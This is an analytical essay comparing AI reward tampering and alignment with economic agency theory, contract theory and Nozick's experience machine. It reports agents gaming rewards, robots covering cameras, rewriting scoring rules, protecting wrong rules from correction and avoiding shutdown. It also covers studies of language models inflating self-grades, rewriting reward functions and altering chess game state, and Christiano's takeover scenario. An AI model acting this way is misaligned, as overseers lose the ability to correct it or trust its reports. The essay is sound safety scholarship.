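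*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives idealised AI agents a "delusion box", which resembles Nozick's experience machine. The box is a program, written by the agent, that can replace anything the agent would otherwise observe. A reinforcement learning agent uses it to show itself the maximum reward. A goal-seeking agent also uses it, because its goal is defined by observations and the box can supply the ones that would indicate success. A prediction-seeking agent uses it to make its inputs predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids using it constantly, because it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself.

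The reinforcement learning agent may use the box even if it isn't certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward the agent expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the agent earns at least p if it uses the box and at most pr + (1 − p) if it doesn't, so it will use the box if p exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is two-thirds when r is 0.5.

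An agent that has deluded itself may still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can alter the agent's program. The deluded agent gets the maximum reward for as long as its program survives, so under their assumptions its best strategy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive.

### Three ways to judge a plan

An example adapted from Everitt and colleagues distinguishes the ways an agent might evaluate tampering. A robot is scored once, at the end of the day, by a rule that gives 1 point for each diamond and −1 for each rock that the robot's camera shows in a goal area. Two diamonds and five rocks are within reach. The robot can collect the diamonds, rewrite the rule to give 1 point for each rock as well and collect everything, or stick nine pictures of diamonds over its camera lens.

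| Plan | Score the robot will receive | Present rule, applied to what the camera will show | Present rule, applied to where the stones will be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the diamonds | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rewrite the rule and collect everything | 7 | −3 | −3 |
| Cover the lens with pictures | 9 | 9 | 0 |

A robot that maximises its future score will cover the camera lens, or rewrite the scoring rule if it can't reach the camera. If it instead judges plans by its present rule, it has no reason to rewrite that rule, but it will still cover the lens if the rule scores camera images. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent makes this mistake because its goal, though fixed, concerns only what it observes. The robot reliably does the task only if it applies its present rule to its own prediction of where the stones will be.

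Someone who refuses Nozick's machine may be reasoning the same way. They know they would feel satisfied inside it, but they judge that future by what they want now, which is to write a great poem and not just to seem to have written one.

### Remedies and their assumptions

Everitt and colleagues treat changes to the rule and changes to its inputs as separate problems. For changes to the rule, they start from a 2007 proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Let R(Sₜ; Θₜ) be the reward for Sₜ, the state of the world at time t, under Θₜ, the rule in force at that time. A standard agent maximises the sum of these future rewards. Under Schmidhuber's proposal, an agent planning at time k instead maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), so it evaluates every future state by the rule in force at time k.

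This agent may protect its rule even when the rule is wrong. Suppose the designer got the rule backwards, so that it gives 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond, and a user will correct it if the robot passes by. Under the present rule, avoiding the user and collecting five rocks scores 5, while being corrected and then collecting two diamonds scores −2, so the robot avoids the user. Everitt and colleagues' solution is an agent that plans as if it will always follow its present rule, whatever happens to the rule. Such an agent has no reason to go out of its way to avoid the user, and once corrected it collects diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect a good rule from accidents.

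They prove that this agent has no incentive to influence its rule, assuming that the rule affects the world only through the agent's actions and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. The first assumption fails if other people can inspect the rule, because the agent might change the rule to convince them that it will cooperate.

Another approach is to treat the user's corrections as evidence about a true reward that the agent can't observe. The same idea underlies the off-switch game, a model of whether a system will let people turn it off. An agent that treats corrections this way gains nothing by faking them, much as someone who wants to know their temperature gains nothing by warming the thermometer. However, the designer has to specify how corrections relate to the true reward. The agent can't learn this from data, for much the same reason that Armstrong and Mindermann's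 observers couldn't separate preferences from mistakes. An agent with the wrong specification may dismiss a valid correction. It may also value information enough to interrogate the user by force.

A variant avoids that specification by using what the user would have taught the agent if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. This agent may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made in those circumstances.

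To handle false inputs, Everitt and colleagues build on Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to base rewards on what the agent believes about the world rather than what it observes. The robot with pictures over its lens still believes that the stones haven't moved. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and observations are sometimes accurate enough to keep those beliefs realistic. Hibbard argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with an inaccurate model of the world has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

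None of these designs would have stopped the boat from going in circles, because they don't specify what the reward should be. They also assume that the system chooses its actions by evaluating future rewards. Everitt and colleagues set aside the possibility that training produces a model with aims of its own. Developers use rewards to adjust a language model's behaviour, but the model needn't use a reward rule to choose its actions, so there may be no step at which developers could make it use the current rule.

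### Falsified reports in economics

Economists have modelled tampering since at least the 1980s. *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) studies a cautious person with an uncertain income who shares the risk with someone indifferent to it. Others can see the income, but the person can falsify what they see at a cost. Suppose hiding a dollar costs 30 cents. The person will hide income if each reported dollar adds more than 30 cents to what they owe. Full insurance would take the whole dollar, so a contract that gives no reason to lie must leave the person some of the risk. For a broad class of costs, Lacker and Weinberg find that the payment under the best such contract is flat over a range of low incomes, then rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of income. They also show that a contract that tolerates some lying can be better.

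Crocker and Slemrod (2006), in *The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation*, explain why owners might tolerate exaggerated profit reports. In their model, a manager chooses how hard to work, sees the true profit and then reports a figure to the owner. A small exaggeration has almost no downside for the manager, so any bonus that rises with reported profit leads to some exaggeration. A flat salary would keep the reports honest but give a manager without shares no reason to work.

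In their worked example, profit lies between 0 and 1 and averages a/(1 + a), where a is the manager's effort. Effort costs a³/3, and exaggerating profit by e costs e²/2. If the owner could see everything, the best effort would be 0.62, for an expected gain of 0.30 after costs. If the manager owns no shares and the owner sees only the report, the best contract leads to an effort of 0.38 and a gain of 0.23. The manager then reports an average profit of 0.47 when the true average is 0.27. The owner isn't fooled, because higher profits still lead to higher reports, so the owner can infer the true profit from the report, as the bank did with its applicants' scores.

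Test inputs can also be false. Some car makers installed "defeat devices" that reduced emissions only during official tests, which is like putting pictures over the lens. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) show in *Test Design under Falsification* that if cheating is expensive enough, a regulator can raise the standard until only makers of acceptable cars will cheat to meet it, much as the school did with its 120-book threshold. If cheating is cheaper, the regulator may have to approve some bad cars at random so that their makers have less reason to cheat. If cheating is free, the test is useless unless the regulator can detect it.

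Lacker and Weinberg argued that the revelation principle fails when people can falsify at a cost. Crocker and Slemrod reply that it survives if the designer separates what a person privately tells the mechanism from the report they file. Someone could then honestly disclose their income and be told to report a different figure. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, the regulator sees only the test results, and requiring honest inputs would rule out the best test.

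### Where the parallel breaks down

The robot, the manager and the person offered the experience machine can all improve a signal without improving what it was supposed to indicate. But Nozick asks what would be good for the person, while the economists and AI researchers ask what an agent will do. An agent may use a delusion box even if doing so is bad for the agent, so a proof that it will use the box is no evidence that using it would be good for the agent.

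Economists and AI researchers differ mainly in what they can change. An employer can't redesign a manager's wish for money, so economists change the contract. They also assume that falsifying has a known cost. In *Score-based mechanisms* (2024), for example, presenting the true score costs nothing, and the cost of presenting a false one can depend on a person's skill at gaming or discomfort with lying. Everitt and colleagues instead change how the agent evaluates its plans, which doesn't require such a cost. This is an advantage for software, where changing a number may take one step. The economists' result about costless cheating suggests that developers who can't change how a system evaluates plans should invest in detection.

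Everitt and colleagues don't mention the economics of falsification in their review of related work. Economists have engaged more with neighbouring research in computer science. For example, *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (2026) lists Hardt and colleagues' *Strategic Classification* among earlier work on costly lying.

### What people choose, and why

Philosophers long treated people's refusal to enter Nozick's machine as decisive against hedonism. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested whether people refuse simply because they are attached to the life they have. He told three groups of 24 students that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. He told one group that their real life was in a maximum-security prison and another that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and he gave the third no description. The Internet Encyclopedia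 of Philosophy reports that only 13% chose reality, but this figure seems to come from the prison version, where people had an obvious reason to stay in the machine.

Later researchers found that other changes to the story also made people less likely to choose reality.

| Researchers | Scenario | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2014) | Nozick's 1974 machine | 84% |
| Weijers (2014) | A stranger who has already spent half their life in a machine | 45% |
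| Hindriks and Douven (2018) | A short version of Nozick's machine | 71% |
| Hindriks and Douven (2018) | A pill that gives pleasure without changing what people perceive | 47% |
| Weijers (2018) | A machine for one person | 58% |
| Weijers (2018) | The same, but family and friends have all entered their own machines | 32% |

Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 points of the 40-point difference between the first two scenarios to removing irrelevant details from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality. The last two rows suggest that much of what people value in reality is the people they know there. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that risk aversion may influence the choice. So attachment to the status quo probably explains only part of the refusal.

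These experiments weaken an argument about well-being, but they don't show whether a trained system will tamper, which depends on its training and on what it can access. De Brigard's reversed question, however, has a counterpart for the robot. Suppose someone has already rewritten the robot's rule to give a reward of 1 for each rock as well as each diamond. Under the new rule, keeping it and collecting everything is worth 7, while restoring the original and collecting only diamonds is worth 2. A robot that judges plans by its present rule, and foresees how a change would affect its behaviour, will keep the corrupted rule. So its refusal to tamper is not evidence that its objective is the right one.

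### Evidence from trained systems

Limiting the size of the reward doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to tamper. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), all 80 reinforcement learning agents with bounded rewards learned to tamper across four settings. In one setting, all 20 agents solved the task when they couldn't tamper, but only one of 20 solved it when they could.

Language models can tamper too. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* examined models that graded their own answers. When the grades determined the reward, the models inflated them without a matching improvement in accuracy. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened less than 1% of the time, but neither retraining the models to stop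 simpler forms of gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated it. Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told reasoning models to beat a strong chess program, and some altered the stored game position.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates Denison's and Bondarenko's studies as weak but consistent evidence. It concludes that models can behave this way and questions only whether they would under natural conditions, since Denison and colleagues used an artificial series of tasks. According to OpenAI, some of its agents interfered with the grading of an evaluation in July 2026, outside any experiment on tampering.

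## Incomplete instructions and the principal-agent comparison

Whoever wrote the scoring rule for the diamond-collecting robot had to do so before knowing what the robot would come across. People who sign contracts have the same difficulty. A homeowner and a builder can agree on a price and a floor plan, but they can't list every buried pipe, sick bricklayer and new regulation that might affect the work. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every case.

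### How people fill the gaps in contracts

Some gaps exist because nobody foresaw the case, and others because writing it down would have cost too much. People also leave out terms that a court couldn't apply, a problem LaCroix calls non-verifiability. For example, both parties may see that some work is careless, but neither can prove it to a judge.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) defined ownership of an asset as the right to decide how to use it in cases a contract leaves open, which they called a residual right of control. Ownership can affect what people do before any such case arises. In a version of an example from Hart and John Moore (1990), a chef can spend 100 learning to cook dishes that would be worth 240 to a tycoon, but only aboard a particular yacht. No contract can specify the learning, so the parties bargain over the 240 afterwards, and everyone who could block the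 deal gets an equal share. If the yacht's skipper owns it, three people share the 240, so the chef expects 80 and doesn't learn the dishes. If the tycoon owns it and could hire another skipper, only the chef and the tycoon share the 240, so the chef expects 120 and learns them.

Courts and customs also fill gaps in contracts. Judges read in implied terms, such as a duty to act in good faith, and people in a trade usually know what others in it expect. Legal scholars have urged economists to pay more attention to both.

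The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a related problem that philosophers call open texture. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly excludes cars, but it may be unclear whether it excludes bicycles or roller skates. The builder's contract has a gap because nobody mentioned the pipe, whereas the park rule is uncertain because the meaning of "vehicle" has unclear boundaries. The two problems are analogous at most, because someone who foresaw every case could complete the contract but would still have to write it in words whose boundaries are unclear.

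### The reward function as a contract

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue that a reward function is a kind of incomplete contract between a designer and an AI system. Designers leave gaps in reward functions for much the same reasons that people leave gaps in contracts. They borrow from economics the premise that misalignment is normal, so designers should plan for gaps rather than expect to write a perfect reward function.

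Their main argument is that AI systems lack the outside structure of law and culture that fills gaps in human contracts. The earlier *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room, because its reward covers only the box. A human mover would walk round the vase, although the contract probably doesn't mention vases. The mover knows that people don't want their vases broken, and expects to pay for a broken one or lose the job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers build systems that can connect an incomplete instruction to this outside structure, as people do.

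A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing can now generally state that a mover should avoid the vase. But a system rewarded only for moving boxes may lack the mover's reason to act on that knowledge.

Rewards are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts, but the theory of ownership doesn't carry over. The chef's decision depends on wanting money and foreseeing how the bargaining will go, whereas a change of owner doesn't by itself change what a robot learns. Ownership may still affect what people do. A developer who expects to share a safety feature's benefits with several other companies may decide, like the chef, that the feature isn't worth paying for.

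### Deference and the value of information

An off switch works somewhat like a residual right of control, since whoever holds it can step in when the designer's instructions don't cover a case. But a court will protect an owner's rights, while a machine may be able to disable its switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave the switch enabled.

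In a game studied by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by announcing its plan and letting the human decide. Suppose the action is worth 40 to the human with probability 0.6 and −60 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0 on average, the same as switching off. A human who knows the action's value will approve it only in the good case, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

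Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this reasoning exactly analogous to a theorem about free information that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. After hearing the answer to a question, you can still do whatever you would have done without it. Your best choice given each possible answer is therefore at least as good as the choice you would have made in ignorance, and this remains true when you average over the answers. The off-switch result is the case with two options (act or do nothing) and one question (whether the action is good). The two formulations are formally equivalent here because a human who knows the answer does exactly what the robot would do if it knew, so the value of deferring equals the value of the information, which is 24.

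Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey anticipated Good's theorem in an unpublished note, as did Hosiasson in a neglected 1931 paper. David Blackwell compared sources of information in work from 1951 and 1953, which QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains. One source is at least as useful as another for every decision if and only if you could imitate the second by adding noise to the first. Good's theorem covers the case where the second source is pure noise. A human who sometimes errs is a noisy version of one who never does, so listening to them is worth less, but its value is never negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name the theorem about information but cite neither Good nor Blackwell.

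The human's decision has to depend on how good the action is. If lightning hit the switch at random, waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching off. For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that deferring beats the best alternative by

σ² × (average sensitivity of approval to value) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

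The sensitivity is how fast the human's chance of approving rises with the action's value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if it were overruled equally often but at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so a designer can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. Exaggerating the uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and this drawback grew with the number of actions available.

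### Mistaken and badly informed humans

Good's theorem covers people who hear advice and then choose for themselves. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a deferring robot gives up that choice. Giving it up makes no difference if the human is always right, but it can make deferring worse than acting if the human sometimes rejects good actions and approves bad ones.

The table shows the earlier example at different levels of robot confidence. The last column gives the highest rate of human error at which deferring is still the robot's best option.

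| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 24 | 50% |
| 90% | 30 | 36 | 14% |
| 99% | 39 | 39.6 | 1.5% |

In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob may book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking at once is worth 40 on average and deferring to an infallible Alice is worth 40.5, so Rob does better to book without asking if her answers are wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7. Listening to Alice and then choosing is worth 40, but only because Rob would book whatever she said, since even after a refusal the booking would be worth about 2.8 on average.

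Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that gathering information before acting is rational only when it makes what you do depend on the answer to a question. If Alice is infallible, deferring to her makes the booking depend on whether it would be good for her, but if she is fallible, it depends on what she says, which Rob may reasonably trust less than its own estimate.

Sometimes a machine shouldn't defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Neth accepts that refusing to defer can be rational but replies that everything then depends on the robot's initial beliefs. Suppose the robot in the table is 99% sure that the action is good, the true probability is 60%, and the human errs 5% of the time. By the robot's estimate, acting is worth 39 and deferring 37.6, so it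 acts. In fact, acting is worth 0 and deferring 21.6. The robot's uncertainty was supposed to protect people when designers couldn't write down the right reward, but the right initial beliefs may be just as hard to write down.

A robot may also refuse to listen. Good's theorem assumes that an agent maximises expected value and is certain to revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth describes decision theories that give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Under these theories, it can be rational to avoid free information because it might be misleading. An agent may also avoid free information if it dislikes acting on imprecise probabilities or suspects that it will revise its beliefs incorrectly. That suspicion would often be justified, because exact revision is NP-hard in general. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that, if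 the human isn't fully rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that a robot with private information should sometimes avoid being shut down, even when the human is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the robot. Suppose an action's value is the sum of two parts. Only the robot knows the first, which is 50 or 0, and only the human knows the second, which is 20 or −30. All four combinations are equally likely, and the robot can't tell the human what it knows.

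If the robot always defers, a human whose part is −30 will stop it, because the robot's part averages only 25. They then miss out on 20 whenever the robot's part was 50. Always deferring yields 22.5 on average. If the robot acts without asking when its part is 50 and defers when it is 0, the average rises to 27.5, the highest possible. LaCroix's point that different information can cause trouble between parties with identical interests therefore also applies here. But a robot with bad aims could give a real designer the same excuse for not asking.

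### Hanson's objection to a takeover scenario

Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, agents in economic models usually have interests of their own. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson used those models to argue against a scenario by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher.

In the first part of Christiano's scenario, machine learning makes society much better at pursuing whatever is easy to measure, such as profits or a low number of complaints to the police. Eventually companies raise profits mostly by manipulating consumers, and the police suppress complaints instead of preventing crime. In the second part, training produces systems that seek influence. They behave well as long as that helps them gain it, but eventually many of them fail or seize resources at once, and people can't recover control.

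Hanson's objection concerns agency rents, which are what an agent earns beyond what the principal would need to pay for the work if the principal could see everything. An example adapted from *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) shows where they come from. A mine yields $2,000 of gold with probability 2/3 if the miner works hard and 1/3 if not, and otherwise yields $500. Hard work costs the miner the equivalent of $33, and the owner can't observe it.

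On a fixed wage the miner does not work hard, and the mine yields $1,000 on average. A bonus of $100 for a $2,000 find makes hard work just worthwhile, because hard work raises the chance of the bonus from one third to two thirds. The mine then yields $1,500 on average, of which the owner keeps $1,433. The miner earns an average bonus of about $67 for work that cost about $33, and the difference is the rent.

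Hanson thinks rents and losses probably grow roughly in line with the activity. If you multiplied every sum in the example by ten, both the rent and the owner's profit would be ten times as large. Christiano's fear, as Hanson reads it, requires losses to grow so much faster than the activity that people end up worse off than before they had the agents. Hanson knows of no support for this in the agency literature, which hasn't found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. The agents it studies are typically perfectly rational already, and their rents are modest. Hanson compares people who use advanced AI to a twelve-year-old monarch, who doesn't obviously do worse by choosing more capable advisers.

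Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They asked Christiano, who denied that the scenario needs unusually large rents. Ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems collectively rich, and people would then have a smaller share of influence over the future even if they were wealthier than before. They would be worse off in absolute terms if this led to conflict. Carlier and Davidson conclude that agency theory is consistent with the first step, since it predicts some rents when monitoring is imperfect, but doesn't address the later ones, such as whether agents will use their earnings against the principal.

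They also considered an older scenario, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a powerful system achieves its goal in a disastrous way that nobody foresaw. Suppose the miner can also use explosives, which take no effort and always expose $2,000 of gold, but later flood the mine at a cost of $10,000. If the owner doesn't know this and offers the bonus, the miner will use explosives and the owner will lose $8,100. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that anyone can write down a model like this, and that economists may have had little reason to study it because the conclusion follows so immediately.

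This weakens Hanson's argument considerably. In a standard model, the owner knows everything the miner could do and hires the miner only if that beats leaving the mine alone. On average, then, delegation can't make the owner worse off. Such models contain no disasters because of this assumption, so they are poor evidence about cases where it is false. Carlier and Davidson searched the literature and asked several specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent, so Hanson's child monarch has very little theory behind it.

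Some of the theory even supports the opposite conclusion. Hanson lists conditions that make agency problems worse, including hidden information, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate. Copies of one AI model might coordinate more easily than rival courtiers. But Carlier and Davidson note that copies are cheap, so competition among AI systems could keep rents low. Which effect dominates depends on the particular systems and markets, and existing models don't determine it. Hanson is still right that greater intelligence doesn't by itself imply greater losses. Anyone who thinks it does has to explain what the principal doesn't know or can't control.

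### Assumptions that don't carry over

Standard agency models differ from AI training in at least five ways.

| Assumption | Standard agency model | Trained AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Hard work costs the agent something | The owner pays for the computing |
| Participation | The agent can refuse the job | The developer can run the system without its agreement |
| Penalties | A court can enforce them | The system has no money to forfeit |
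| Rationality | The principal understands the agent's options | The system may find options that nobody considered |
| Preferences | The agent already has them | Training shapes them, sometimes in unintended ways |

The miner needs a bonus only because hard work is unpleasant. If the miner didn't mind hard work, the owner could ask for it, pay no bonus and keep the full $1,500. An AI system that avoids gold mining would presumably do so because training had given it some other aim, and a theory about laziness doesn't predict what that aim would be. This objection applies less to the multitask model, in which the employee neglects quality even without disliking work in general.

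Voluntary participation makes hiring more expensive, because a job has to be at least as good as the agent's alternatives, but it also gives the principal information. An insurer that offers a cheap policy with a large excess and an expensive one with none can learn something about customers from the policy they choose. A developer can offer a system a similar choice, but the system's selection reveals something only if it cares about the terms.

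Stuart Armstrong objected to Hanson that agency theory relies on institutions that can enforce contracts, and that these might not cope with advanced AI. Carlier and Davidson reply that people who couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems would quickly realise this and stop using them. But this assumes that people would notice in time and still be able to stop, which is not the case in Christiano's scenario. Carlier and Davidson also doubt that repeated dealings could replace enforcement, because a system strong enough to defy the police would have little to gain from people's continued cooperation. They suggest that computing power could play the role of wages in the models if a system wanted more of it.

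The difference in preferences matters most, because employers can't redesign what their employees want, but developers can try to train a system to share their aims. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a person and an artificial agent are not inherently misaligned, and that misalignment arises because nobody can specify the right reward for every situation in advance. LaCroix agrees that the agent has only the values people program into it.

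In *Of Models and Tin-Men*, Phelps and Ranson (2023) argue that this is wrong for language models, which are usually already trained when they reach their users. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task and found that both overrode the objectives of the person they were working for. Both views can be right about different principals. The company that trains a model has some choice over its preferences, while a customer who rents access to it has to take them as given, as an employer does with an employee.

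### What three recent comparisons establish

In January 2026, Rauba and colleagues considered AI systems in which one language model divides a task among several others. The supervising model may not have access to what the others have read, how their parameters produce their answers, or what reasoning they left out of their reports. The authors identify the two standard problems of hidden information and hidden action. They also argue that economists who study mechanism design had already defined what is described by terms such as "covert subversion", which come from research on scheming (AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals).

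They make a good case that economists' questions apply. If the models' goals conflict, the supervisor has to consider what each model gains by withholding information. But the evidence that the goals conflict comes from experiments on language models, and those experiments don't prove a formal equivalence with the principal-agent problem. Their mining example assumes that effort is costly and that the agent values pay, so it can't show that bonuses would work on a language model. Some of the information is hidden only because the developer chooses not to collect it. A developer can record everything a model reads, or run it again on the same input to see whether it gives the same answer, while an employer can't rerun an employee's day under identical conditions.

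LaCroix makes a broader comparison, classifying misalignment by whether the objective is wrong, whether people can tell what the system is doing, and whose interests count. Predictive policing can involve all three. Past arrest records are a biased stand-in for crime, the people in them can't easily see how the system uses the records, and those people have the least power to correct it. Improving the objective for the police would not necessarily help the people in the records.

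This supports LaCroix's conclusion that alignment is partly a question of governance, since no agreement between a developer and a system can settle a dispute between a developer and the public. But the classification doesn't predict when harm will occur. Under LaCroix's definition, an alignment problem can arise whenever the system and its principal have different information, which is true of almost any delegation. The definition also stretches "principal" to include everyone the system affects. Economists have models in which several principals share an agent, but a resident stopped by the police hasn't delegated anything. Economists would normally call the harm to that resident an externality, and would consider regulation or liability before redesigning the agent's contract.

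In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses the economics of agency to identify problems with AI agents, and the law of agency for principles to deal with them. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI system to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't cover which sites the system may use, when it should ask for permission or whether it may delegate to other systems. Courts have dealt with similar questions about human agents for centuries. But Kolt argues that the comparison has limits, because incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail with systems that make decisions people can't interpret and work faster than people can follow. Kolt therefore proposes new technical and legal infrastructure to make such systems visible and to assign liability for what they do. The article discusses how to apply existing principles, and doesn't test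 whether the proposals would work.

In law, an agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty, whereas an agent in economics may put their own interests first. The standard American legal definition, which Kolt quotes, also requires both people to consent to the relationship. Software sold as an "AI agent" isn't a person and can't consent, so it doesn't meet this definition. A user who assumed it owed them loyalty, as a lawyer or estate agent does, would be relying on a duty that nobody had accepted. If the system lost the $100,000, the user couldn't recover it from the software, and a court would have to decide whether the developer, the seller or the user should bear the loss.

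## How much the fields cite and work with one another

Kolt's article on AI agents draws on economics and law as well as computer science. Several teams have analysed thousands of papers at a time to find out how common such borrowing is. Most of these teams compared AI safety with AI ethics, or AI as a whole with other disciplines. Nobody appears to have counted how often alignment papers cite economics or philosophy, or the reverse, so the evidence is indirect.

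### Who writes papers together

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They started with 102,329 papers, kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords, and used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones. Of the keywords, 114 belonged to AI safety, which includes alignment, and 102 to AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Each paper's score was the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list, and each author's score came from their papers.

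They then linked every pair of people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of these links, 83.1% joined two authors from the same field. This percentage is their measure of homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. With two groups of roughly equal size, it would be about 50% if people ignored field when choosing co-authors.

Roytburg and Miller checked this against two null models, which are randomised versions of the network. One keeps all the collaborations but shuffles the authors' labels, and the other keeps each author's number of co-authors but changes who those co-authors are. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either null model.

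Shuffling the authors' labels is too easy a test to pass, though, because the labels come from papers the authors wrote together. Suppose every author has three papers, a coin toss decides whether each paper counts as safety or ethics, and the majority decides the author's label. Two people who share one of their three papers will have the same label 62.5% of the time, although nobody chose co-authors by field. Shuffling the authors' labels would lower this to 50%. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and recalculate the authors'. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 83.1% reflects people's choice of co-authors.

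Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused" on one field, which can't be quite right. Someone who has written only safety papers can't have co-written a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers, so among such authors the figure would be 100%. They presumably assigned authors with mixed records, who made up 51% of the network, to one field or the other.

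They also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. In the abstract, including the version published in 2026, they attribute more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but their results are about authors, not papers. The table compares these results with the null models.

| Measure | Real network | Shuffled labels | Changed co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
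| Chains that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Chains that pass through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% | not given |

The best-connected 5% of researchers are on almost as many of the chains when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random as they are with the real labels. A few prolific people connect the whole network, so their importance is only weak evidence of a divide between safety and ethics. The last row is better evidence, but the distance between the two fields is modest. Two ethics researchers were less likely to be within five steps of each other (15.0%) than a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were.

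Vocabulary also partly defines the groups. "Reward hacking", "specification gaming" and "Goodhart's law" are all on the safety list, so a paper that uses these terms counts towards safety whoever wrote it. A paper that calls the same problem a "perverse incentive" might not count at all. The language model removed irrelevant papers, but the scores still came from the keywords.

Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship between safety and ethics researchers. This measure misses cases where people read and use a result without working with the person who found it. The study also has no separate category for economists or philosophers.

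In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) compare AI papers by computer scientists alone with papers they wrote with social scientists or humanists, a group that includes economists and philosophers. They identified each author's field from earlier publications and used a trained classifier to find sentences about ethical or social concerns in 101,919 papers from 2014 to 2024. Mixed teams devoted 20.9% of their sentences to such concerns, compared with 7.8% for teams of computer scientists alone. But the mixed teams' share of all such sentences fell from 25.7% in 2014 to 3.8% in 2024, while the share from teams of computer scientists alone rose from 49.0% to 71.2%. The study doesn't separate economists from historians, and its papers come from a repository that computer scientists use, so it misses work that economists and philosophers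 publish elsewhere.

### How far papers engage with the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied the content of 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences, laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to rate how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. By their definition, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged.

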